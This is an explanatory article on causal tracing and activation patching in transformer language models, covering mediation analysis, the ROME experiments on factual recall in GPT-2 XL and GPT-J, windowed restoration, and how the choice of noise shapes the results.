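# Using noise in hidden states to find which transformer modules restore a prediction

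## Transformer modules, confidence and causal effects

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model contribute to a particular prediction. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and records the probability of "Seattle" as the next word. The researcher then adds random noise to the part of the internal state that represents "Space Needle", which lowers that probability. The researcher then restores the original value of one internal part at a time and measures how much of the probability returns. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained neural network carries out. Understanding it requires some knowledge of the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all large language models, and of mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference that separates the routes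 by which a cause produces its effect.

### The hidden state as a running sum

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, the hidden state, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. At the start the vector encodes little more than which token it is and where it stands in the text. Every layer then adds to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

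$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is one token's hidden state after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is the output of that layer's attention sublayer, and $m^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) sublayer. "Module" is a convenient word for either sublayer. After layer 20 the state is still the starting vector plus forty module outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: whatever one module adds stays available to all later modules, unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

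Attention moves information between tokens. An attention sublayer has several heads that run in parallel; GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. For a given token, each head computes weights for that token and the ones before it. It multiplies each of those tokens' states by a matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the current token's state. An MLP transforms each token's state separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. In GPT-2, the MLP's input includes the attention output of the same layer, while GPT-J, an open model from 2021, computes the two in parallel. Both models add the attention and MLP outputs to the token's state.

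Only attention moves information between tokens. The model predicts from the hidden state of the last token, so noise on "Space Needle" can reach the prediction only through attention. An MLP that acts on "Needle" can affect the answer only if attention in later layers carries its output to the last token.

After the last layer, the model normalises the last token's state, rescaling it to a standard size. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i z_i^2}$ for a state $z$ with $d$ entries. The model then multiplies the result by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because the state is a sum, so is each logit, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based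 Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out the share that each module contributes. The divisor depends on the whole state, so a change in one module's output also rescales the other modules' shares. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) freezes the divisor at its value in the intact run, which makes the shares add up exactly.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

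$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is now the logit of token $i$. The probability of the chosen token is the model's confidence in it. Equal changes in a logit can produce very unequal changes in confidence. Take a vocabulary of three cities with logits of 5 for Seattle, 3 for Paris and 2 for Rome. Seattle's probability is 0.84, and if its logit drops by 2 the probability halves to 0.42. Had Seattle started at 9, the same drop would have moved it only from 0.997 to 0.976.

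Some recent models keep several parallel residual streams per token instead of one. In *mHC* (2025), a learned matrix mixes the streams at every layer, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopts this design for a series of large models. Each module receives a weighted combination of the streams, and its output is spread back over all of them. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not carry over directly. In such a model, "the hidden state at layer 15" is a matrix, and an experimenter has to decide whether to restore one row or all of them.

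### Reading an activation and changing it

An activation is any value the network computes on the way to its output. Researchers usually study what activations contain by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that, because the probe is trained separately from the model, a high score shows a correlation between the state and the property but does not establish whether the model's own prediction depends on that property. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' states.

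*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) contains a starker case. On trials where a model had just chosen the wrong candidate, a linear probe on the final layer's hidden state picked out the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, which is 37 times the chance rate. No module comes after that point to make use of the information. Only the normalisation and the unembedding remain, and they favoured another token. (The researchers trained the probe on these very failures, an advantage the unembedding never had.)

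Overwriting an activation gives causal evidence. The researcher runs the same prompt through the same weights and changes one vector. If confidence changes, that edit caused it, because nothing else about the run was different. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability questions into three ascending levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Probes reach only the first level, while overwriting an activation reaches at least the second.

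### Total, indirect and direct effects

Changing the prompt is also an intervention, but it alters most of the network at once, so it can't isolate the effect of one module. Mediation analysis can. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the definitions that interpretability researchers later adopted. One of Pearl's examples is a drug that causes headaches, which patients tend to treat with aspirin. Aspirin may have its own effect on the disease, so the drug can act both directly and through aspirin. Holding aspirin intake constant isolates the direct effect. The indirect effect needs a different method, because holding a variable constant can't switch off the direct effect. Pearl proposed withholding the drug, giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug, and seeing what changes.

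Now put the prompt in place of the drug, one module's output in place of aspirin, and confidence in the right answer in place of recovery. The graph has three nodes. One arrow runs from prompt to module and another from module to confidence. A third runs straight from prompt to confidence and stands for every path through the network that misses the module. With invented numbers, the four possible runs might look like this:

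| Prompt | Module's output | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 0.80 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0.10 |
| corrupted | clean | 0.30 |
| clean | corrupted | 0.50 |

The total effect is the difference between the fully clean and fully corrupted runs, 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Changing only the module in the corrupted run gives the indirect effect, 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Changing everything except the module instead gives Pearl's direct effect, 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

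These last two add up to 0.60, 0.10 less than the total. Pearl showed that direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear systems, but they need not in nonlinear systems such as transformers. The missing 0.10 is an interaction effect, because the module's clean output raises confidence more when the rest of the network is clean too. The module therefore has a second, equally reasonable score. Putting its corrupted output into the clean run lowers confidence by 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, compared with 0.20 from the first method.

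Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two scores always differ by exactly this interaction. They also measure how much it changes the ranking of attention heads. On a subject–verb agreement task, where the two prompts differed in a single word, the two scores ranked the heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). When the task was to complete a sentence with the right person's name, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The authors call the 0.20 in the example the "pure" indirect effect and the 0.30 the "natural indirect effect", whereas Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the 0.20, which is what causal tracing measures.

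In an extreme case, the whole effect comes from the interaction. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment cures this patient, but its natural direct effect is zero, and if aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is also zero. If a module played the same role as the aspirin, restoring it alone would show no effect, even though the prediction depended on it.

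### From gender bias to facts

Pearl's quantities are hard to measure in medicine because they require the same patient both with and without treatment. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, recognized that a researcher can run a language model on the same sentence with and without any intervention. They used this to locate gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They expressed the total effect as a proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of a neuron (a single entry in the hidden state), they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it had taken under "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the prompt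 to "man" and held the neuron at its value under "nurse".

For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences and swapped "she" for "he". In GPT-2 small, changing 10 heads matched the effect of changing all 144, and the first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. This is good evidence that the effect is concentrated in a few heads, but it is weaker than it sounds. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the match doesn't mean they had no influence. Direct and indirect effects also came close to adding up to the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is nonlinear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since offered an explanation for the attention results. The size of the interaction depends on how much the prompt change alters the module and the rest of the network, and swapping one pronoun alters both very little.

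Meng and colleagues applied the method to factual recall with two changes. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's tokens, where Vig and colleagues had swapped a word, and they measured confidence as the probability of the correct completion. The total effect is confidence in the clean run minus confidence in the corrupted run. The indirect effect is confidence after one clean state is restored in the corrupted run, minus confidence in the corrupted run without it. Meng and colleagues left out the direct effect because they found it noisy and uninformative. They called the procedure causal tracing, a name now used for the version with noise. The wider family of methods that copy activations from one run into another is now called activation patching, and *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) counts it among the standard tools for analysing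 language models.

### Two senses of "restore"

In causal tracing, an experimenter saves an activation from a clean run, writes it into a damaged run, and checks whether the model's confidence returns. A model can also recover part of a lost prediction on its own, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They left the prompt intact and replaced the output of a single attention sublayer with that sublayer's output on other prompts. Later modules changed their own outputs in response. At middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss in the logit of the model's preferred token.

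A three-node graph fits this case too. The cause is now the module's own output, the mediator is the set of all later modules, and the outcome is the answer's logit. Suppose a module adds 2.0 to that logit. If a researcher removes its output and freezes every later module at its clean value, the logit falls by 2.0. Self-repair research calls this the module's direct effect, meaning its contribution through the residual stream alone. If the researcher lets the later modules respond to the removal and they add back 1.4, the total loss is 0.6. In Pearl's drug example, the direct effect is the one that avoids the mediator, so when the prompt is the cause and the module is the mediator, the direct effect is the one that bypasses the module.

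Restoring a clean value while its surroundings are still damaged tests whether that value is enough to recover the answer, whereas removing a value without replacing it shows how the rest of the network responds to the loss. The module in the last example contributes substantially to the answer in the intact model, but it would look minor to a researcher who only removed values and watched the output.

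In practice the two can occur in the same run. After the experimenter restores a clean state, all later modules run without further intervention, so the indirect effect in causal tracing already includes their response to it. The noise may also cause some compensation before the experimenter restores anything, making the corrupted run's confidence higher than it would be from the damage alone.

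## The three runs of causal tracing and what they showed in GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT-2 series, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. After the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", it gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.93. Adding random noise to the tokens of "Eiffel" cuts that to about 0.1. The rest of the prompt still indicates that a city comes next, but the model has lost most of the evidence about which one. For this prompt, restoring a single hidden state raises the probability of "Paris" most at the last token of "Eiffel" in roughly layers 10 to 20 and at the last token of the prompt from about layer 30 onwards.

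### The algorithm

Causal tracing searches for such places systematically, using a prompt whose subject occupies tokens $a$ to $b$ and whose correct next token is $o$. The hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is $h_i^{(l)}$, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding that enters the first layer.

The clean run supplies the saved activations and the confidence in the right answer, $\mathbb{P}[o]$.

In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds noise to the embedding of every subject token:

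$$h_{i*}^{(0)} = h_i^{(0)} + \epsilon \qquad \text{for } i \in [a, b]$$

The noise $\epsilon$ is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation about three times that of the embeddings. The other tokens start out undamaged. The damage reaches the tokens after the subject once they attend to it, while any tokens before the subject stay clean throughout, because attention only looks backwards. Confidence is now $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$, and the total effect is

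$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

The restored run repeats the corrupted run with the same noise, except that at one token and one layer the experimenter writes in the saved clean state. The indirect effect of the state is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

where the first term is the confidence in the restored run. Repeating this for every token and every layer gives a grid of indirect effects, which researchers usually draw as a heat map.

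*Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023) rebuilds the procedure step by step for GPT-2 XL. The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" has seven tokens, because the tokenizer splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le". A full map therefore takes 7 × 48 = 336 restored runs, one for each token at each layer. The probability of "Seattle" fell from 97.6% in the clean run to 2.6% in the corrupted run. The other leading candidates in the corrupted run were "Los", "San", "Toronto" and "Chicago", with probabilities between 2.5% and 3.3%.

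The noise removed the information about which city was correct, but the model still predicted a North American city. An indirect effect on this prompt therefore measures how much restoring a module's output helps the model choose Seattle over other cities. A module that uses only "in downtown" to predict that a city comes next produces the same output in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring that output changes nothing.

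A single draw of noise may be unusually mild or harmful, so Meng and colleagues repeated the process ten times for each prompt with fresh noise and averaged the results. For a seven-token prompt, that makes 3,360 restored runs per map. They did this for 1,000 prompts.

They also needed facts that GPT-2 XL could already complete correctly. They started from templates in CounterFact, their dataset of factual statements, and extended each one by repeatedly adding the model's most probable next token. They kept the texts in which the correct answer came up before any other capitalized word, cut each text off just before the answer, and sampled 1,000 of the results. The correct answer is therefore the model's top prediction on every prompt, but its average probability was only 27.0%.

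### What one state recovers on average

Noise on the subject lowered the average confidence from 27.0% to 8.47%. The total effect was about 18.5 percentage points (Meng and colleagues give 18.6), and every indirect effect has to be judged relative to that total. An indirect effect of 6 points, for example, is about a third of the confidence lost to noise.

Apart from states close to the output, the state at the last subject token around layer 15 recovered the most on average. The paper gives two inconsistent figures for this state. In the main text, Meng and colleagues report an average indirect effect of 8.7 points. In the appendix, they report that restoring the state raised confidence to 15.0%, which is only 6.5 points above the corrupted run. Rounding can't explain the two-point gap. This single vector recovers 47% of the total effect by the first figure and 35% by the second.

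Restoring layer 15 gives the highest average confidence across facts, 15.0%, but individual facts peak at different layers. When Meng and colleagues chose the best layer at the last subject token separately for each fact, average confidence after restoration was 19.5%. Averaging layer by layer flattens peaks that don't line up, so the 15.0% understates how concentrated the effect is within one prompt. The 19.5% probably overstates it a little, because the highest of 48 noisy values is likely to be one that noise has raised.

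### The late site and the early site

Parts of the map follow from the architecture, whatever the model has learned. Restoring a token that comes before the subject does nothing, since the noise never reached it. Restoring the last prompt token in the first few layers does very little, because almost no information from the subject has reached it yet, so its clean and corrupted states are nearly identical. Restoring the same token after the last layer brings confidence back completely, because the model predicts from that state. The effect at the last token therefore has to rise somewhere between the first and last layers. Meng and colleagues call the region where it is strong the late site, and they did not find it surprising.

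"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" counts the early site as a discovery. This site is the cluster of strong effects in the middle layers at the last subject token, well before the end of the prompt. The architecture doesn't require it. The model could have kept the parts of a name in separate states and combined "Space", "Need" and "le" only at the last prompt token. Restoring the state at one of those name tokens would then have recovered only that token's share of the effect. Instead, one restored vector recovered between a third and a half of the average total effect while the states for the rest of the name stayed corrupted. By the middle layers, that vector must already hold much of what the model needs from the whole name.

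Meng and colleagues tested whether the early site might appear at the last subject token simply because that is the last token with noise on it. When they also added noise to the token after the subject, the effects shrank somewhat but were still concentrated at the last subject token. They attributed the decrease to the model losing some information about the relation between subject and answer.

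Meng and colleagues also compared their maps with integrated gradients, an older attribution method that scores each activation by how sensitive the output is to small changes in it, summed over 50 steps. On the same prompts, the integrated-gradient maps were scattered and highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle-layer MLPs. They concluded that tracing is the more informative method. The comparison is weaker evidence that the traces are correct, because sensitivity to a small change and recovery after a large correction are different quantities, and one can be spread out even when the other is concentrated.

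### Separating MLPs from attention

Restoring a hidden state at layer 15 restores everything that all modules up to that layer have added at that token, so the result combines the contributions of MLPs and attention. To separate them, Meng and colleagues overwrote only a module's output, $m_i^{(l)}$ or $a_i^{(l)}$, with its clean value and left the rest of the sum corrupted.

Restoring one module's output at a time barely recovered the prediction. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" interprets this as a sign that the decisive information builds up over many layers, so it uses windows of ten layers instead. The score for layer $l$ measures the effect of restoring the MLP outputs of layers $l - 4$ to $l + 5$ at one token, with the window cut short at either end of the model. Attention is scored separately in the same way. The score plotted at layer 17 therefore covers layers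 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network.

At the last subject token, MLP windows had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6 points. Attention windows at the same token reached only 1.6. At the last prompt token attention was the more important of the two. The appendix to the paper also gives the confidence after restoration, both at the location that is best on average and at the location that is best for each fact:

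| What the experimenter restores | Best location on average | Confidence there | Confidence at each fact's own best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | last subject token, layer 15 | 15.0% | 19.5% |
| Ten MLP outputs | last subject token, around layer 17 | 15.0% | 23.6% |
| Ten attention outputs | last prompt token, around layer 32 | 16.5% | 19.4% |

For hidden states, the search covered only the last subject token, because the final state of the last prompt token would otherwise always rank first. The MLP figure of 15.0% is 6.5 points above the corrupted run, which agrees with the 6.6 points in the main text. The appendix and main text therefore disagree only on the result for single hidden states.

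Attention had the larger peak, at 16.5%, which is 8.0 percentage points above the corrupted run, compared with 6.5 for MLPs. MLPs had the larger effect where the model processes the subject, and attention had the larger effect where it produces the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that MLPs matter more in general. Within individual prompts, the MLP effect was often stronger than the average suggests. In a typical prompt, restoring some window of ten MLPs brought confidence most of the way back, to an average of 23.6%, compared with 27.0% in the clean run.

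### Freezing the MLPs

The window result depends on overwriting ten modules together. In a second test, Meng and colleagues restored only one hidden state to find which later modules carry its effect to the answer.

They first ran the corrupted prompt and saved the output of every MLP at the last subject token. They then repeated the restored run, putting the clean state in at layer $l$, but this time they held all MLP outputs at that token to the saved, corrupted values. They call this severing the MLPs from the computation graph. At a later layer $k$, the state of the token is then

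$$h_i^{(k)} = h_{i,\,\text{clean}}^{(l)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k} \left( a_i^{(j)} + m_{i*}^{(j)} \right)$$

where $m_{i*}^{(j)}$ is the MLP output from the corrupted run. The attention outputs $a_i^{(j)}$ are free to change, so attention at this token can still respond to the repair, and later tokens can still read the repaired state. The MLPs at this token cannot respond. In Pearl's terms, the experiment measures a path-specific effect: the part of the indirect effect that travels along routes avoiding those MLPs.

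Meng and colleagues compared the two versions layer by layer. Freezing the MLPs eliminated the effect of states in the lowest layers, while states in higher layers kept nearly all of their effect. Freezing attention at the same token instead produced no such transition.

In the ordinary restored run, restoring a clean state at a low layer recovers part of the answer, so the state contains enough for the rest of the network to use. When the MLPs are frozen, restoring the same state no longer helps, so MLPs above it must process its contents before they can affect the prediction. A clean state from a higher layer already includes the outputs of those MLPs, so it can affect the prediction without further processing. The transition between these two cases falls in the middle layers, so the necessary MLPs are there.

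One weakness of the test is that a frozen MLP still adds its output to the hidden state. That output was saved from a run in which the subject was corrupted with noise, so it may push the state away from the right answer as well as failing to push towards it. This interference could cause part of the drop in effect. The attention result makes this less of a concern, because freezing attention outputs from the same corrupted run did no comparable harm, although MLP outputs might be larger.

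The test also acts on all of the token's later MLPs together, so it gives good evidence that MLPs in the middle layers are needed as a group, but very little evidence of how much any one of them contributes.

### The hypothesis that middle-layer MLPs recall facts

Meng and colleagues proposed the following mechanism based on these results. Each MLP in the middle layers receives a state that encodes the subject and produces an output that encodes properties of the subject that the model memorized in training. These outputs accumulate in the hidden state of the last subject token. Attention in the high layers then copies the total to the last token of the prompt, where the model turns it into a word.

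The proposal fits an earlier view of MLPs as key–value memories, in which the first matrix detects a pattern (the key) and the second writes out the associated information (the value). For "Space Needle", the key would be the assembled name and the values would include its location. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that the order of the middle layers hardly matters, so a model could store any fact equally well in any of their MLPs. They based this on earlier evidence that swapping transformer layers changes a model's behaviour very little. Tracing had not tested the conjecture, so they tested it by editing the weights of a single MLP.

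The results from restoring single states, the results from restoring MLP windows, and the extra-noise check all point to the last subject token. The MLP windows and the freezing test also suggest that MLPs are involved. The claim that these MLPs look up facts is an interpretation, because a module that reshaped information already in the state so that later attention could read it would also raise the model's confidence when restored and lower it when frozen.

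Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the tracing and freezing tests on GPT-J, using 501 facts that the model predicted correctly and again ten draws of noise for each. Freezing the MLPs at the last subject token opened a large gap in the early layers, which shrank after layer 8, and they took layers 3 to 8 as the critical range. Freezing attention did not change the curve, which helped reconcile the hypothesis with another result. In GPT-J, unlike GPT-2 XL, restoring attention outputs in the earliest layers of the last subject token had a strong effect. They think attention is assembling the subject's name there, before any recall. GPT-J has only 28 layers, so it may have to do this in one or two layers, while GPT-2 XL can spread it over more.

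The ten-layer window is less precise in GPT-J, where it covers more than a third of the network. The freezing test doesn't need such a window for the state it restores, so it is the better of the two for judging depth in this model.

Meng and colleagues found similar maps in GPT-2 medium (334 million parameters), GPT-2 large (774 million) and the open model GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In GPT-NeoX, strong attention effects appeared in earlier layers, and restoring clean states at subject tokens before the last one tended to lower confidence. A partly restored name may be worse than a fully damaged one if the restored part makes a different answer more likely.

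### How much of the peak comes from the windows

The claim about specific middle layers depends on a curve that Meng and colleagues obtained by restoring ten layers at once. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested what happens to the curve when layers are restored one at a time. They used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts selected from Meng and colleagues' data, and worked at the last subject token with the same kind of noise and measure of confidence.

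They restored each MLP output separately and then added up the effects of neighbouring layers. For a window of five centred on layer 4, for instance, they summed the separate effects of layers 2 to 6. If a window is no more than the sum of its members, this total should match the effect of restoring all five together. It did not:

| Layers in the window | Peak effect of joint restoration, relative to the peak of the summed single-layer effects |
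|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Without any windows or summing, the single-layer effects had only a weak peak, at layer 15. In further single-layer experiments with other measures of confidence and another way of corrupting the prompt, Zhang and Nanda found a weak peak in the middle layers or none. (The first few layers do score high, but they set those aside because the first MLP in GPT-2 has a large influence on the output whatever the task.)

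For windows of ten, the summed single-layer effects reach about 63% of the joint peak (1/1.59 ≈ 0.63). So most of a window's effect is also present when its layers are restored one at a time, even though each layer's effect looks negligible. This agrees well with the idea that MLP outputs accumulate, but it weakens any claim about a particular layer, because the sharp peak in the published curves is due in good part to the window.

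Zhang and Nanda offer two conjectures about the rest of the gap. The first is that when an experimenter restores only layer 13, the MLPs in layers 14 to 22 still compute their outputs from a noisy state and may undo the effect of the restoration. Restoring all ten layers prevents this. If this conjecture is right, part of the window's score measures protection from damage and is weak evidence of what the layers do in a run without noise. The second conjecture is that the layers in the window together carry out a step that no single layer can manage, such as a large boost to the answer's logit. If so, the score reflects real cooperation, and the single-layer scores are too low.

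Self-repair could also contribute. If restoring one MLP output leads later MLPs to add less of the same information, each single-layer effect comes out too small. Restoring the whole window avoids this by also setting the later outputs in the window to their clean values. This would happen even in a linear network, where the effect of restoring an early module alone includes both its own contribution and the changes it causes in later modules. Joint restoration excludes the changes inside the window, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the single-layer effects only if those changes, on balance, work against the answer.

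Some of the gap also comes from measuring confidence as a probability. Suppose ten modules each add 0.08 to the answer's logit, and the corrupted run starts at 8.5%. Restoring them one at a time gains about 0.64 points each, or 6.4 in total. Restoring them together gains 8.6 points, 1.34 times as much, even though the modules don't interact. This can't explain the whole gap, because Zhang and Nanda found that joint restoration typically gave a peak at least 20% higher across all their combinations of window size, measure and corruption, including when they measured logits.

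They advise starting with single layers and using windows only when the individual effects are too small to see. By that rule, using windows for GPT-2 XL was defensible. The result supports a claim about ten layers acting together at the last subject token, centred somewhere in the middle of the network.

### Traces that break the pattern

Averages over 1,000 facts can hide exceptions, and Meng and colleagues published several, along with a typical case. In the typical case, the model splits "NTFS", a Microsoft file system, into several tokens, and the decisive MLPs act at the last letter. "Windows Media Player" also has Microsoft as its answer, but its last word hardly matters. The decisive MLPs act at "Windows", and some of the information seems to pass through attention at "Media". For the Tokyo headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the important word is "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".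 For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it is "Madame".

In the last two cases, Meng and colleagues also ran the freezing test token by token. The hidden states at the earlier word had a decisive effect, while the state at the end of the name had little. In one of the two cases, restoring the state at the end of the name lowered the model's confidence.

In each of these exceptions, the name suggests the answer before its last token: "Windows" is enough to suggest Microsoft, and "Mitsubishi" is enough to suggest Japan. In a name such as "Space Needle", neither word suggests much on its own. So the decisive token may be the one at which the name first becomes specific enough for the answer, which is the last token for most names in the sample. If so, the role of the MLPs would be unchanged, and the rule about the last subject token would reflect how names work. The average map would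 also blur together lookups at different tokens, much as it blurs together peaks at different layers.

The title "Madame" is another reason for doubt. It suggests that the person was French, and a French person probably died in France, so a model could answer correctly without having memorized anything about this particular woman. Selecting prompts only requires a correct answer, so it doesn't exclude such guesses. A map of indirect effects also looks much the same for a good guess as for a remembered fact.

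The piano example does not fit any version of the pattern. The model must name the instrument a person plays, and its confidence is low from the start. No window of MLPs inside the subject's name has a decisive effect. The model seems to predict "piano" mainly from the word "performing" in the prompt. The noise covers only the subject, so whatever "performing" contributes on its own remains in the corrupted run. That contribution is not part of the total effect, and restoring clean states cannot show which modules produced it.

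## How the choice of noise shapes the result

Every indirect effect is measured relative to the corrupted run, so changing the corruption can change the whole map of effects. An experimenter who uses noise has to choose its size, its distribution, the tokens that receive it and the number of draws to average. Meng and colleagues varied several of these settings and found the same broad pattern each time. Later researchers questioned the use of noise itself, because random vectors are unlike any input a model receives in training, and its response to them may not show much about how it processes words.

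### How much noise is enough

Meng and colleagues found noise of one standard deviation of the token embeddings, instead of the usual three, too weak. Suppose one entry of an embedding varies across tokens with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the experimenter adds independent noise with standard deviation $k\sigma$. The correlation between the clean and the noisy entry is then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + k^2}}$$

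which is 0.71 for $k = 1$ and 0.32 for $k = 3$. At three standard deviations the noise supplies nine tenths of the variance and the original embedding one tenth.

Even this noise doesn't delete the subject. An embedding in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries, and a decoder with access to every token's embedding could pick the one nearest to the noisy vector. It would mistake token $x$ for token $y$ only if the noise in the direction from $x$ to $y$ exceeded half the distance between their embeddings. If embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, two unrelated ones would lie about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \times 1600} \approx 57\sigma$ apart. Half of that is more than nine standard deviations of the noise, so such mistakes would almost never happen. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, and those of similar words lie closer together, but much of the information probably survives. The model's confidence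 falls largely because it wasn't trained on such vectors.

### Two noise levels for GPT-J

A rule of three standard deviations gives a different absolute noise level for each model. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues give 0.1. Arora's replication uses 0.1346 as three standard deviations, which would make 0.1 about 2.2 standard deviations. Meng and colleagues lowered the noise to 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX to match the size of those models' embeddings. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.094 for GPT-J, nearly four times the 0.025 that Meng and colleagues used, and cites them for the figure without further explanation.

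The most likely reason is that 0.094 follows the three-standard-deviation rule for GPT-J. That would put $\sigma$ at 0.031, which is plausible given GPT-2 XL's 0.045. Then 0.025 would be only 0.8 standard deviations, less than the level that Meng and colleagues considered too weak. If 0.025 were three standard deviations instead, 0.094 would be more than eleven. Neither paper settles this. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* later traced GPT-J using the three-standard-deviation rule and again found a causal structure like GPT-2 XL's, so the pattern in GPT-J doesn't depend on the choice of 0.025.

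The rule also does not specify which embeddings to measure. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates the standard deviation from subject tokens, separately for each model. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), a study of Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, measures it over a body of text and reports a single figure of about 0.3. Copying an absolute figure from one model to another can therefore change the strength of the noise relative to the embeddings severalfold. A paper that reports only "three standard deviations" is also hard to reproduce exactly.

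Noise that follows the rule can still fail to damage the prediction. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which examines how Qwen and OLMo models evaluate sources, used three standard deviations and ten draws, but in some conditions the noise barely changed the model's numerical estimate. The study divides each restoration effect by the total effect, so a near-zero total effect produces enormous scores, and it had to cap the most extreme 5% at each end. Checking the total effect for each prompt before interpreting its map is an easy precaution.

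### Shape and number of draws

Meng and colleagues also tried two other noise distributions. One was a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings, so entries that vary together in the embeddings also varied together in the noise. The other was uniform between $-3\sigma$ and $3\sigma$. Both lowered the model's confidence enough for tracing, but less than the standard noise did.

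Much of that difference may come from the size of the noise, which changed along with its shape. Uniform noise on that interval has a standard deviation of $3\sigma/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7\sigma$, while the matched noise varies only as much as the embeddings. The check is good evidence that the pattern survives moderate changes in the noise. Isolating the effect of shape would require adjusting each kind of noise until all of them caused the same loss of confidence.

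Arora's code fixes one noise draw and uses it in every restored run. This makes the cells of a map comparable with one another, but the peculiarities of that draw affect them all. Averaging over ten independent draws, as Meng and colleagues did, cuts the random error from the choice of draw by a factor of about three ($\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$). Averaging does not reduce errors common to all draws, and the main objection to noise concerns an error of that kind.

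### The off-distribution objection

During training, a token's embedding takes one of a fixed set of values, about 50,000 in GPT-2. A noisy embedding matches none of them, and it can produce hidden states in later layers that never arose in training. The modules weren't trained to process such states. The model's confidence may therefore fall both because it has lost information about the subject and because its modules are malfunctioning. Restoring a clean activation could raise confidence by fixing either problem, and the indirect effect doesn't distinguish between them.

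Token replacement avoids this. The experimenter swaps "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", which changes the right answer from Paris to Rome but keeps the prompt ordinary. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement on their 145 pairs of factual prompts. Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, and each served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. In GPT-2 XL, restoring windows of five MLPs at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 under noise and a much weaker one under replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement. GPT-2 large showed a similar contrast.

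Malfunction is one possible explanation, but the two corruptions also test for different information. "The Colosseum" is still a famous European landmark, so replacement tests only for what distinguishes the two buildings. Noise obscures everything about the subject, including what the buildings share, and a clean activation can restore all of it.

Replacement also leaves the model with a strong wrong answer, Rome, whereas noise may leave only weak candidates. Suppose a restored module raises the logit of the right answer by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged. If the answer starts at 3%, as it might after noise, its probability rises to about 19%. If it starts at 0.1%, as it might after replacement, it reaches only 0.7%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda also saw the weaker peak under replacement when they measured the logit difference.

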